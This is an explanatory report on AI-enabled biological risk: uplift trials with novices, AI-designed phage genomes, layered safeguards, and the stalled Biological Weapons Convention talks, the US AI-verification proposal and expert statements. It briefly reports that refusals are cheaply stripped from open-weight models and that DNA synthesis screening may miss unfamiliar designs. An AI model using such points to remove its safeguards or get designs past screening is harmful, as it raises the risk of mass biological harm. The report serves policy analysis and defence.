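# International coordination on AI and biological risk: institutions, expert statements and their effects

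## What is AI-enabled biological risk, and why is it an international problem?

AI-enabled biological risk is the increase in the likelihood or severity of biological harm due to artificial intelligence. The harm can be deliberate, as when someone makes and releases a pathogen, or accidental, as when one escapes from a laboratory. Biological weapons are much older than AI, and the Biological Weapons Convention (the Convention), in force since 1975, already bans their development, production and stockpiling. Experts disagree about how much AI changes the problem.

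They disagree partly because they have no AI-enabled attack to study. None had happened when Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* appeared in February 2026, so they have to argue from examinations, laboratory trials and published designs.

### Two kinds of model, two ways to add risk

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of tasks, including answering biology questions. Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, and predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems. For example, AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and Evo generates long stretches of DNA. Both kinds of model are dual-use, meaning that the abilities that help a vaccine laboratory could also help someone who wants to start an epidemic.

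AI may increase biological risk by giving more people the expertise to cause harm, or it may make the worst possible harm greater by helping an already capable group design a pathogen more dangerous than any found in nature. The first worry is mostly about general-purpose models, and the second is mostly about biological models. At present, people with a motive rarely have the skill, as Transformer noted, and cheap expert advice could narrow that gap.

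Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better someone does a harmful or dual-use task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that evaluators should report uplift separately for each type of user rather than as a single number. A lone actor gains information and help with troubleshooting but must still do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. A state programme gains less relative to its existing capabilities, but a small gain may matter more there because of its staff and laboratories.

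The two kinds of model are also becoming less distinct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves) that operate specialised biological tools for a user who types ordinary sentences. According to the report, there is little research on how much this helps a beginner, and its effect on overall risk is unclear.

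### From an idea to a release

Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the American research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that a chatbot's answer takes an attacker only a small part of the way to an attack. The attacker must then obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Technical and practical barriers exist throughout this process, and safeguards can add to them at several points.

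| Where it acts | What the safeguard does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers leave data on dangerous pathogens out of a biological AI model's training. | Further training can partly undo the omission, as Chan and colleagues report of one model. |
| Model | Developers train it to refuse, filter questions and answers, or reserve sensitive functions for users whose identity and purpose they have checked (trusted access). | RAND found it cheap and easy to strip refusals from models that anyone can download. |
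| DNA order | Sellers check orders for synthetic DNA or RNA for dangerous sequences, and check the customer (synthesis screening). | Many systems look for likeness to known hazards, and an unfamiliar design may resemble none of them. |
| Laboratory | Institutions control who handles which materials, and how. | An insider has already passed the checks. |
| Public health | Authorities detect outbreaks, trace their source and supply vaccines and drugs. | Most of this starts once people are ill. |

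The DNA order gets special attention because it is where a digital design starts to become physical. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an assessment by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, points out that a biological threat becomes real only when someone physically produces the agent. Anyone who has to buy DNA to do that depends on a seller, who can refuse the order.

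None of the five points is enough alone. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) proposes using nine safeguards together because they work against different people. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or a state can work around such barriers, so RAND aims instead to raise its costs and its chances of getting caught. Some of the nine safeguards would take years to build.

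### What novices can do with a chatbot

General-purpose models do very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, did better on such questions than 94% of the experts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

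That is a large effect, yet novices seem to get much less out of a model than it can produce alone. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that novices with LLM help scored 28% on the virology test, compared with 22% for leading experts without it and 55% to 61% for the latest models by themselves. Some of the gap between the assisted novices and the models alone may come from comparing newer models with older ones. Even so, a person who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, or does not know what to ask next, cannot make full use of a model's expertise.

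None of this involves hands-on laboratory work either. One of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial so far, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), said the team ran it because models had begun to outperform virologists on written tests, but it was still unclear whether novices could use them to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial run by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety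 classifiers that normally screen conversations. Both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains (P = 0.759). But the LLM group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that LLMs raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval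 from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a benefit of about two and a half times.

The trial's low statistical power limits how much reassurance this offers. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore only weak evidence that LLMs made no difference, though it is better evidence against an enormous effect, at least for novices with mid-2025 models. Unlike a real attacker, the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or combine the steps into one continuous project. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, without authority over the design.

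Tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people acquire by doing it, is one explanation for why the models did not help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single LLM, which fits this explanation because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The models' answers were also often wrong. In the DNA assembly task, they frequently produced incorrect sequences and reagents. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told a reporter in comments carried by Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

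In November 2026, a SecureBio and RAND team followed up the February trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The team found frequent incorrect advice in participants' transcripts and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. A mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. New models do not improve a novice's manual skills, but they tend to give better advice. If wrong advice accounted for much of the failure, the February result understates what novices could do with newer systems.

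SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only foundational laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, is more skeptical. He told the reporter Torres spoke to that producing a deadly agent is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. A transcript shows the quality of the advice but not what people can then do with it in the laboratory. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help settle that question.

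Bengio and colleagues explain that such trials are scarce partly because a researcher who tests AI help with actual weapons work could inadvertently break national security law or the Convention itself. Teams therefore use harmless stand-ins, and much of the relevant data, especially on state actors, is classified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly reaches a mixed verdict. Models match or exceed experts on many relevant benchmarks. One recent developer study found that AI helped substantially with stand-ins for acquiring a weapon, while earlier studies, often with small samples and models that were soon outdated, had found little or no help. The report adds that nobody knows whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk. Experts had also not settled whether AI mainly makes skilled people faster or enables unskilled people to do work they otherwise couldn't.

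### A genome written by a model

The best-known evidence about biological models concerns bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In *Generative Design of Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, published in *Science* in August 2026, King and colleagues used models trained on millions of natural genomes to design complete phage genomes. Sixteen worked in experimental tests, according to the journal's summary, carried by Homeland Security Newswire. A mixture of the new phages quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural phage. This is promising for medicine because doctors need new ways to kill resistant bacteria.

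Until then, AI had designed proteins and short portions of genomes. A whole genome is harder to design because its parts depend on one another, and in a small virus the genes can overlap. In a commentary in the same issue, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes now exists without the governance to steer it.

The phages cannot infect people, and the team based its designs on ΦX174, a small and well-studied phage. Chan and colleagues describe a series of increasingly advanced achievements: predicting a structure, improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, writing a genome, constructing a viable organism, and generating an organism with hazardous properties. The phage work is far along in this series but short of the last step, because a dangerous agent would also have to spread between hosts, cause disease and survive outside the body,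 among other traits. No published study has experimentally validated an AI design for a new human pathogen.

### Why the National Academies and RAND read the risk differently

In March 2025 a National Academies committee assessed three possible misuses of biological AI models. It found that available tools could design or redesign toxins, though the harm would probably be local. The tools could also model some specific features related to an existing pathogen's virulence, but poor data limited this. They could not design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a model to do so. Physical production remained a bottleneck for all three misuses.

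RAND has grown more worried over time. In an early exercise described by Chan and colleagues, it had teams plan attacks with and without an LLM and found no statistically significant difference in the plans' viability. In August 2024, Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* still listed RAND among the institutions whose experts thought the language models of the time did not increase the risk. A 2025 RAND report, quoted in Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, concluded that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development". By August 2026, Guerra was saying in RAND's announcement of its nine safeguards that AI is lowering the technical, operational and motivational barriers to an attack.

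The two conclusions are compatible, and much of the difference between them comes from what each study examined. The National Academies looked at what biological AI models could newly design, which affects how harmful the worst biological agent could be. RAND's 2025 report examined whether general-purpose models could guide a person through work on existing viruses, which affects how many people could attempt such work.

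Later evidence has weakened each of them. In the Active Site trial, models somewhat newer than those of 2024 did little to help novices in the lab, which makes it harder to claim confidently that the 2024 models already gave meaningful help. The phage genomes weaken the reassurance about designing viruses. The committee had allowed for such a development by recommending an "if-then" strategy, under which named advances in data or models would trigger a fresh assessment. One trigger was a model that could predictably generate a novel virus able to replicate. It is arguable whether 16 phages built on a known template meet the "predictably" condition, but the case for reopening the question is strong.

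### Why one country cannot contain it

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the first difficulty for a government that accepts the more worried reading and acts on it. After a model is released, its developer can no longer enforce safety controls, and no later law can recall the copies. Biological AI models are often open-weight, and they need less computing power than large chatbots, as the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observed, so many more institutions can run or alter them.

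Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The analysts examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 82.5% had at least one open component. About 13 of the 57 (23%) had high potential for misuse, and about 8 of those 13 (61.5%) were fully open, which is too few tools to generalize to the field. Bengio and colleagues cite a separate survey of 375 biological tools, which found that 3% had any safeguards.

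Commercial providers also sell synthetic DNA internationally, and a screening rule in one country does not bind sellers in another. If refused customers can order from abroad, the strict country's firms lose business and its population gains little protection, so every government has a reason to wait for the others. Monitoring also depends on cooperation, because warning signs may look harmless to each company that sees one and alarming only when combined. RAND argues that no single company, agency or nation can build the shared system this requires. It also found that several of its nine safeguards lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

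The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. Enforceable penalties come mainly from a programme that covers listed agents and toxins. The rest of the oversight comes from a mixture of other law, guidance and self-governance.

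If prevention fails, a contagious pathogen can spread far beyond where it was released, as COVID-19 showed. This problem is worst for countries with no AI industry. They cannot regulate a foreign developer or require tests before it releases a model, and many of them have weaker health systems for handling an outbreak. They have also benefited less from AI so far. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries without an AI industry therefore have a strong interest in what developers' home governments require, but no vote on those requirements.

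### Who can act

States make binding law, run health services and join treaties. Some are also actors that other states fear. International bodies, such as the United Nations and the meetings under the Convention, give governments a place to agree on rules, but they depend on their members for money and enforcement. Chan and colleagues list inadequate funding and weak enforcement among the problems of international committees that have tried to write guidelines against the misuse of biotechnology.

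Companies control several of the points where safeguards can be applied. An AI developer decides whether to publish a model's weights and which requests the model will refuse, and a synthesis firm decides whether to fill an order. These companies can add safeguards before any law requires them. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra precautions after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices cause biological harm.

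The remaining group is non-state experts: scientists, national academies, research organisations such as RAND and SecureBio, and international forums. They hold much of the technical knowledge but cannot compel anyone to act, so they work through research, advice and expert statements. Expert statements are public texts that ask others to act or commit the signatories themselves. For example, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of scientists from several countries, has warned that frontier AI is reducing the expertise that biological misuse requires (cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026).

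The same people and money turn up in more than one of these groups. An industry consortium helped pay for the trial that tested the industry's models. The British government's AI Security Institute supplies part of the secretariat for the independent *International AI Safety Report*. Guerra built up the American government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks before she joined RAND, as she recounts in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). When a government adopts something experts have asked for, it may be following their statement, or the experts may have written down what officials they know well were already preparing.

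## What can the Biological Weapons Convention do about AI?

The Convention already outlaws any biological weapon that AI might help someone make. But its states parties have no agreed way to find out who is breaking the ban, no standing panel of scientists to tell them when a new technology matters, and only a tiny secretariat. They have been negotiating over all three gaps since 2022, and the last round of talks was due in December 2026.

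### A ban defined by purpose

Article I bans biological agents and toxins based on their purpose. A state party may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them unless a peaceful purpose, such as making a vaccine, justifies both the type and the quantity. The ban applies "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus designed by an AI model has the same legal status as one isolated from an animal.

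Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, who has reported from the Convention's meetings since 2006, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that it covers even pathogens and toxins that nobody has discovered yet. States parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. Committee text from the 2011 Review Conference reaffirms that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments, including those outside the life sciences.

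The law is less clear about the steps before a weapon exists. Article I covers agents, toxins and the equipment designed to deliver them. A biological AI model is none of these, and Article I does not list research among the banned activities. If a state's scientists used a model to design a dangerous genome and only stored the file, the state could call this defensive research. No body has the authority to rule that the work has become "development", which Article I bans.

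The treaty also binds states rather than companies or individuals. Article IV partly makes up for this by requiring each state to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere under its control. A government could cite Article IV as grounds for a law on screening DNA synthesis orders or testing AI models. However, the article leaves the choice of measures to each government, so a country that requires screening and one that doesn't can both claim to comply.

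Under Article V, states consult one another about a suspected problem, and under Article VI a state can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Russia used both in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity in Ukrainian laboratories. More than 35 of the 42 countries that spoke in the consultations noted the importance of the health and laboratory assistance in question, according to the State Department, itself a party to the dispute, as quoted in Ukrinform's *U.S., Ukraine debunk Russian lies about bio-labs*. Russia's proposal for an investigation failed in the Security Council, where only China voted with Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, can both veto investigations of themselves.

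Article X obliges states to cooperate and to make biology as widely accessible as possible for peaceful purposes, but Shearer, Vahey and colleagues at Johns Hopkins point out that each state decides for itself what this requires. Exporting countries insist on their right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon, while importing countries have long objected to export denials. A government that withheld a biological AI model or a pathogen dataset from foreign users would probably face the same objection.

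### Resolution 1540 and non-state actors

The Convention's drafters were mainly concerned with government weapons programmes. In April 2004 the Security Council addressed non-state actors in Resolution 1540, which binds all UN members, including countries outside the Convention such as Israel. States may not support any such actor that seeks nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against such efforts and control related materials.

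Resolution 1540's definition of related materials includes technology that could help someone design a weapon, provided that a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government could therefore add a particular AI model to its control list and regulate it on that basis, but the resolution does not require this. A Security Council committee collects national reports on implementation but cannot punish a state that does little. People who study chatbots worry about lone actors and small groups. The resolution is better suited to that threat than the Convention is, but it too depends on national governments to act.

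### What the treaty lacks

The Convention's largest gap is the lack of an agreed way to verify that states are keeping their promises. States exchange annual forms, known as confidence-building measures, about their laboratories, outbreaks and defence programmes, but no international inspectorate checks them. Checking would be difficult even with an inspectorate, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and a small sample of a living agent can grow into a large one.

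States spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and laboratory visits to the convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would miss a determined cheat while exposing defence work and company secrets. Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) recounts that they could not because the group decided by consensus.

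The Convention has no permanent source of scientific advice either. It has relied on occasional expert panels and voluntary submissions from national delegations, according to the International Science Council (2025), a federation of scientific bodies. The Council's expert group on the Convention wants a dedicated advisory mechanism. The Convention's five-year review cycle is also too slow for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT two days after the 2022 review conference opened, and by the summer of 2026, with the next conference a year away, scientists had published working phage genomes generated by a model.

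The Biological Weapons Convention also has few staff. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) lists everyone from the treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, who served at the conference: a chief, a deputy, one political affairs officer, two assistants, a consultant and four interns. They supported 137 national delegations. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500 staff.

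### The Working Group and its science mechanism

The 2022 conference set up a Working Group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures", in the words of the mandate that Arms Control Today (2024) quotes. This put verification back on the agenda for the first time in 21 years. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) gives its seven topics:

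- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, which concerns help for a state that a violation has put in danger
- organisation, institutions and finance

AI has no topic of its own. It comes up mostly under science and technology, although it also affects verification and national implementation.

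The conference also proposed two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to promote cooperation under Article X, and left the Working Group to recommend how they should work. Some delegations insist that the two get equal prominence, so drafters have given them parallel texts. As a result, a dispute over export licences can delay the scientific review mechanism.

The proposed science mechanism would have a Review Group open to all states parties and a smaller Reporting Committee to do the concentrated technical work. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this as a hybrid meant to combine broad participation with substance. The experts would serve as individuals, not as government representatives.

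The model for the new scientific mechanism is the Scientific Advisory Board of the chemical weapons treaty, whose 25 members serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms. In August 2025 the Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, presented a chart of the mechanism's reporting powers that drew on those of the board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). The chemical board advises a director-general, who heads an organisation and can commission studies. The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent official, so delegates have had to negotiate who receives the scientists' reports and who can request them.

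By the end of August 2026 they had settled some of this. Under the draft, the Review Group would report to states parties every year and give each review conference a compilation covering five years. The draft also allows temporary working groups on particular subjects, and one of these would be the natural place to study AI. As the draft stood in February, the mechanism's chair could propose such a group between conferences, and it would go ahead unless a state objected in writing. That would be much faster than waiting for the next conference, but any one government could still block a study.

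Delegates also disagreed about whether the scientists themselves must reach consensus. Some wanted consensus reports, though many of them would accept a report that set out the experts' competing views. Speakers with experience of other advisory boards said at UNIDIR's August 2026 meeting that recording dissent openly can be more useful than forcing agreement. This matters for AI because experts still disagree about how much chatbots help a novice in the laboratory. A panel limited to unanimous findings might have to leave out that subject, even though it is the one on which governments most need advice.

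Conflicts of interest were also unresolved when delegates discussed them in August. The draft would require experts to declare them, but some delegates worried that the requirement would be ineffective without penalties. Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself, replied that the threat to a scientist's reputation is penalty enough. AI will test the requirement more than most subjects will, because many of the people who know the most about frontier models work for, or receive money from, the companies that build them.

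### How one objection slows the talks

The Working Group adopts its decisions by consensus, so any state party can block a recommendation by objecting. Most delegations broadly agree on what should happen next. Guthrie says Russia and Iran are the two that have objected in recent sessions. Iran has long had substantive demands and wants every topic treated equally. Russia has seemed to him to use procedural objections to avoid discussing the substance.

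In December 2024, a special conference to adopt the two mechanisms seemed achievable, but Russia blocked the plan, relying on an interpretation of the mandate that almost nobody else shared. If the conference had gone ahead, the science mechanism might have been running before the 2027 review conference.

In August 2025, at the sixth session, Meyer circulated a "rolling text" that delegates could amend line by line. By then the plan also included a separate working group on compliance and verification, open to all states and meeting for 20 days a year between 2027 and the following review conference. Guthrie warned that the whole plan would cost two to three times the treaty's current budget, when many finance ministries wanted no growth in such spending.

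The 2022 conference had encouraged the Working Group to finish before the end of 2025. Its last chance was the seventh session, in December 2025, which ended as delegates were starting page 21 of a 29-page draft. They had agreed on about half the text. Iran had repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation supported. The following Monday, Russia raised procedural objections to the annual Meeting of States Parties for the third year running. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that a suspension meant to last 20 minutes lasted 90, and that the three-day meeting was then cut to one day of formalities. Delegations submitted their planned speeches in writing.

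An extra session in February 2026 brought modest progress. Near its end, Russia suggested that the group had completed only a "first reading" of the text, but Meyer firmly rejected that description, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026).

The ninth session met in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. Meyer opened it by citing recent reports of AI-designed viruses unlike any in nature, probably a reference to the phage work, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. That day, delegates refused to formally confirm some of the passages they had already agreed on informally, starting with the first. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Meyer closed the meeting early and told everyone to go home and think about whether they wanted to be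 serious. The next day, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript, he pleaded, "No more my capital wants, my delegation wants."

Talks moved faster after he divided the hardest issues among small groups. The science group, led by Pakistan, settled the reporting schedule and the make-up of the Reporting Committee. The verification group, led by the Netherlands, agreed on most of what future verification talks should cover. On the last day, the secretariat calculated that 93.5% of the draft was green or yellow.

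That figure overstates how close the deal was, because no state has to stand by its agreement to any paragraph if the whole package fails. Meyer had also set aside some of the most difficult questions, including the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting. The answers to these questions determine how easily a single government could stop the science mechanism after its creation. In August, delegates discussed a draft paragraph under which each review conference would decide whether to renew the mechanism. If that wording survives and conferences keep deciding by consensus, one state's objection could end the mechanism.

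As of 4 December 2026, the tenth and final session was scheduled for 7–11 December. In September Meyer told Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet, that strengthening the treaty requires consensus (*Embaixador brasileiro diz que consenso global é crucial para salvar Convenção*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some individual delegates had begun to wonder whether another forum would work better, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

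Even if the Working Group agrees on a package in December, it can only recommend it, and the 2027 review conference would have to adopt it. Guthrie expects proposals to be developed between then and the following conference, due in 2032, with substantive negotiations on verification only afterwards. Meyer has suggested letting the 2027 conference put some decisions into effect immediately. The science mechanism is the part of the package most likely to help with AI soon, since it could start work while governments are still arguing about inspections.

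### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised people who follow the treaty, because the United States had been unenthusiastic about verification since 2001. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the specialist blog The Trench, noted that the passage on biological weapons took up less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech and that no fact sheet followed. The blog's author has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years.

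The official wording a month later was broader. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 22 October, the United States (2025) promised to apply "modern tools—especially AI" and invited others to help develop a suite of them, rather than a single AI verification system, for enforcement, verification and implementation. It did not explain what data the tools would use or who would run them.

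Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, gave more detail at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as one of the topics. DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their confidence-building forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and trace its source, and improve synthesis screening. He mentioned effective verification measures only at the end and did not connect them to AI. The United States had filed no working paper on the idea for that month's session.

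Most of DiNanno's list would help a government carry out its own obligations. Verification is much harder because it has to convince other governments. A model can look for anomalies in records, but without binding declarations or inspections it would have only public information and forms that states fill in themselves. A state that the model flagged would want to know who had trained it and on what data. At the December event, someone from a non-governmental organisation (NGO) asked how to prepare AI for verification, how to ensure that it works and how to keep confidence in it from eroding. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped the questions.

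Fluegel's article for the Carnegie Endowment, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), is more hopeful. It argues that states should spend less time on the proposal's missing details and more on using the political opening. It points to a real change of tone from the United States, which had resisted many earlier proposals, and notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". The proposal also brought unusual attention to the treaty. A writer for The Trench could recall only three earlier occasions when an American official of DiNanno's rank or higher had addressed a meeting of the treaty's members.

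So far, Trump's speech has changed what American officials say about verification more than what they will accept in the negotiated text. The plan for a working group on verification was already under discussion in August 2025, a month before the speech. In February 2026 the United States proposed that this future group focus on Articles I and II, the core ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks, while many other countries wanted a wider scope. The narrower focus could be a sensible way to keep verification manageable, and the August compromise did borrow language from Article I. But the United States also questioned references to legally binding measures in August.

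### How outside experts get a hearing

NGOs can attend the Convention's public meetings but have no part in the decisions. Forty-eight NGOs and research institutes came to the 2022 review conference. They have fewer opportunities to contribute as a deal gets closer. In August 2026, for example, the small groups that did most of the work met in private. By then, Guthrie observed, delegates had stopped discussing the purpose of science advice and were arguing over legal wording.

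Much of the contact happens at side events, which organisations hold around the official sessions, often over lunch. In August 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, held one on AI and the life sciences, where it presented a statement from the AIxBio Global Forum, an expert group (NTI, 2025). The February 2026 programme lists another, on industry and AI (United Nations, *BWC Industry and AI*, 2026). Small delegations have particular reason to listen to outsiders. Several had only one person available most of the time in August, and two NTI staff members argue in NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that outsiders can put complex science into terms delegates can act on.

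Experts can also address governments directly. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London wrote *Statement on Biological Weapons* (2025), which a speaker from Pace University delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The statement described AI-based verification as an opportunity to modernise the treaty, but said it had to reinforce confidence and cooperation.

Others give documents to delegates. The UN's online collection of meeting papers includes *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), a set of 20 proposals from INHR, which has an office in Geneva. The proposals came from a dialogue, mainly about military AI, that INHR runs with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The participants come from 13 countries and include retired generals, diplomats and people from the private sector. The charity Founders Pledge funded the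 dialogue. A working group on AI and biology began meeting in May 2024 and held some of its discussions around the Convention's meetings in Geneva.

Fourteen organisations endorsed the document, including Johns Hopkins, Tianjin University, St Petersburg State University and a military think tank in India. It covers only harms that could have global impact. It proposes that governments train specialists, test both general-purpose and biological AI models, consider limits on open release, adopt synthesis screening and name an official contact point for other governments. One unusually specific proposal is that evaluators should not confirm a risk in the laboratory if that would mean making something dangerous. Much of the rest is worded cautiously, inviting governments to "consider" or "explore" measures. This may have made it easier for Russian, Chinese and American institutions to endorse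 the same text.

Only recommendation 17 directly concerns the Convention. Under it, governments would consider a mechanism to give states parties scientific support on the risks of AI and other new technologies. States had proposed a science mechanism three years earlier, so the idea did not originate with INHR. At most, the endorsements gave delegates evidence that experts in rival countries also wanted one.

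The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are a set of principles, written by experts, for scientists' codes of conduct. INHR cites them as a model for preventing misuse without blocking useful research. By August 2026 the Working Group's draft report mentioned them, but governments disagreed about the reference. The United States proposed deleting it, Iran wanted the group merely to "take note" of the guidelines, and China, which had already given up "endorse", would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

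UNIDIR has a more official position because it belongs to the UN and organised its two August 2026 meetings on science and technology jointly with the treaty's secretariat. At the first, diplomats and people who had served on other scientific boards discussed the design of the Convention's own board. The meeting came late to affect the board's basic structure, which was already in the draft, but its advice on dissent and on short, readable briefings could still influence how the board works.

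The second meeting showed that the technical work on verification is further along than the American proposal might suggest. VERTIC, an organisation that specialises in treaty verification, and King's College London used a method borrowed from nuclear inspectors to map the steps from obtaining an agent to making a weapon. They listed what an observer might see at each step and which monitoring measures would detect it, and found that the existing confidence-building forms missed some of the signs. Researchers in Hamburg are training an AI model to detect changes in the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process, which might mean that someone has swapped in a strain that makes a harmful agent. Their work is at an early stage and would require access to the plant, which no one currently has a right to demand. In late November, two weeks before the final session, Khotcholava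 (2026) argued in a UNIDIR paper, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, that new measures must cover AI-enabled threats as well as threats to agriculture and materiel.

Meyer, the chair, told delegates at a seminar on national implementation in September 2026 that AI combined with biotechnology can lower the barriers to biological knowledge, citing an Anthropic report on misuse. This account comes from *Постпред Бразилии предупредил об угрозе создания биологического оружия* (2026), an article by the Russian state-owned news agency ПРАЙМ. According to the article, Anthropic had stopped several attempts by AI to create biological weapons. That wording implies the models acted by themselves, and it may be a loose rendering of what Meyer said. The Convention has no scientific body that could have examined the company's evidence and told delegates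 what it did and did not establish.

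## What have AI summits, the United Nations and health bodies agreed?

Since 2023, governments have discussed AI mainly at a series of summits, outside the Convention. Of the four main summit declarations, only the one ministers issued in Seoul in May 2024 mentions biological weapons. More than three times as many countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which does not mention biology.

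### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) has one sentence on biology, in which the countries said they were "especially concerned" about frontier AI's risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". They accepted that the harm could be catastrophic, whether deliberate or unintentional, but did not mention pathogens, weapons or the Biological Weapons Convention. Their definition of frontier AI includes specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, so it could cover some biological AI models as well as chatbots.

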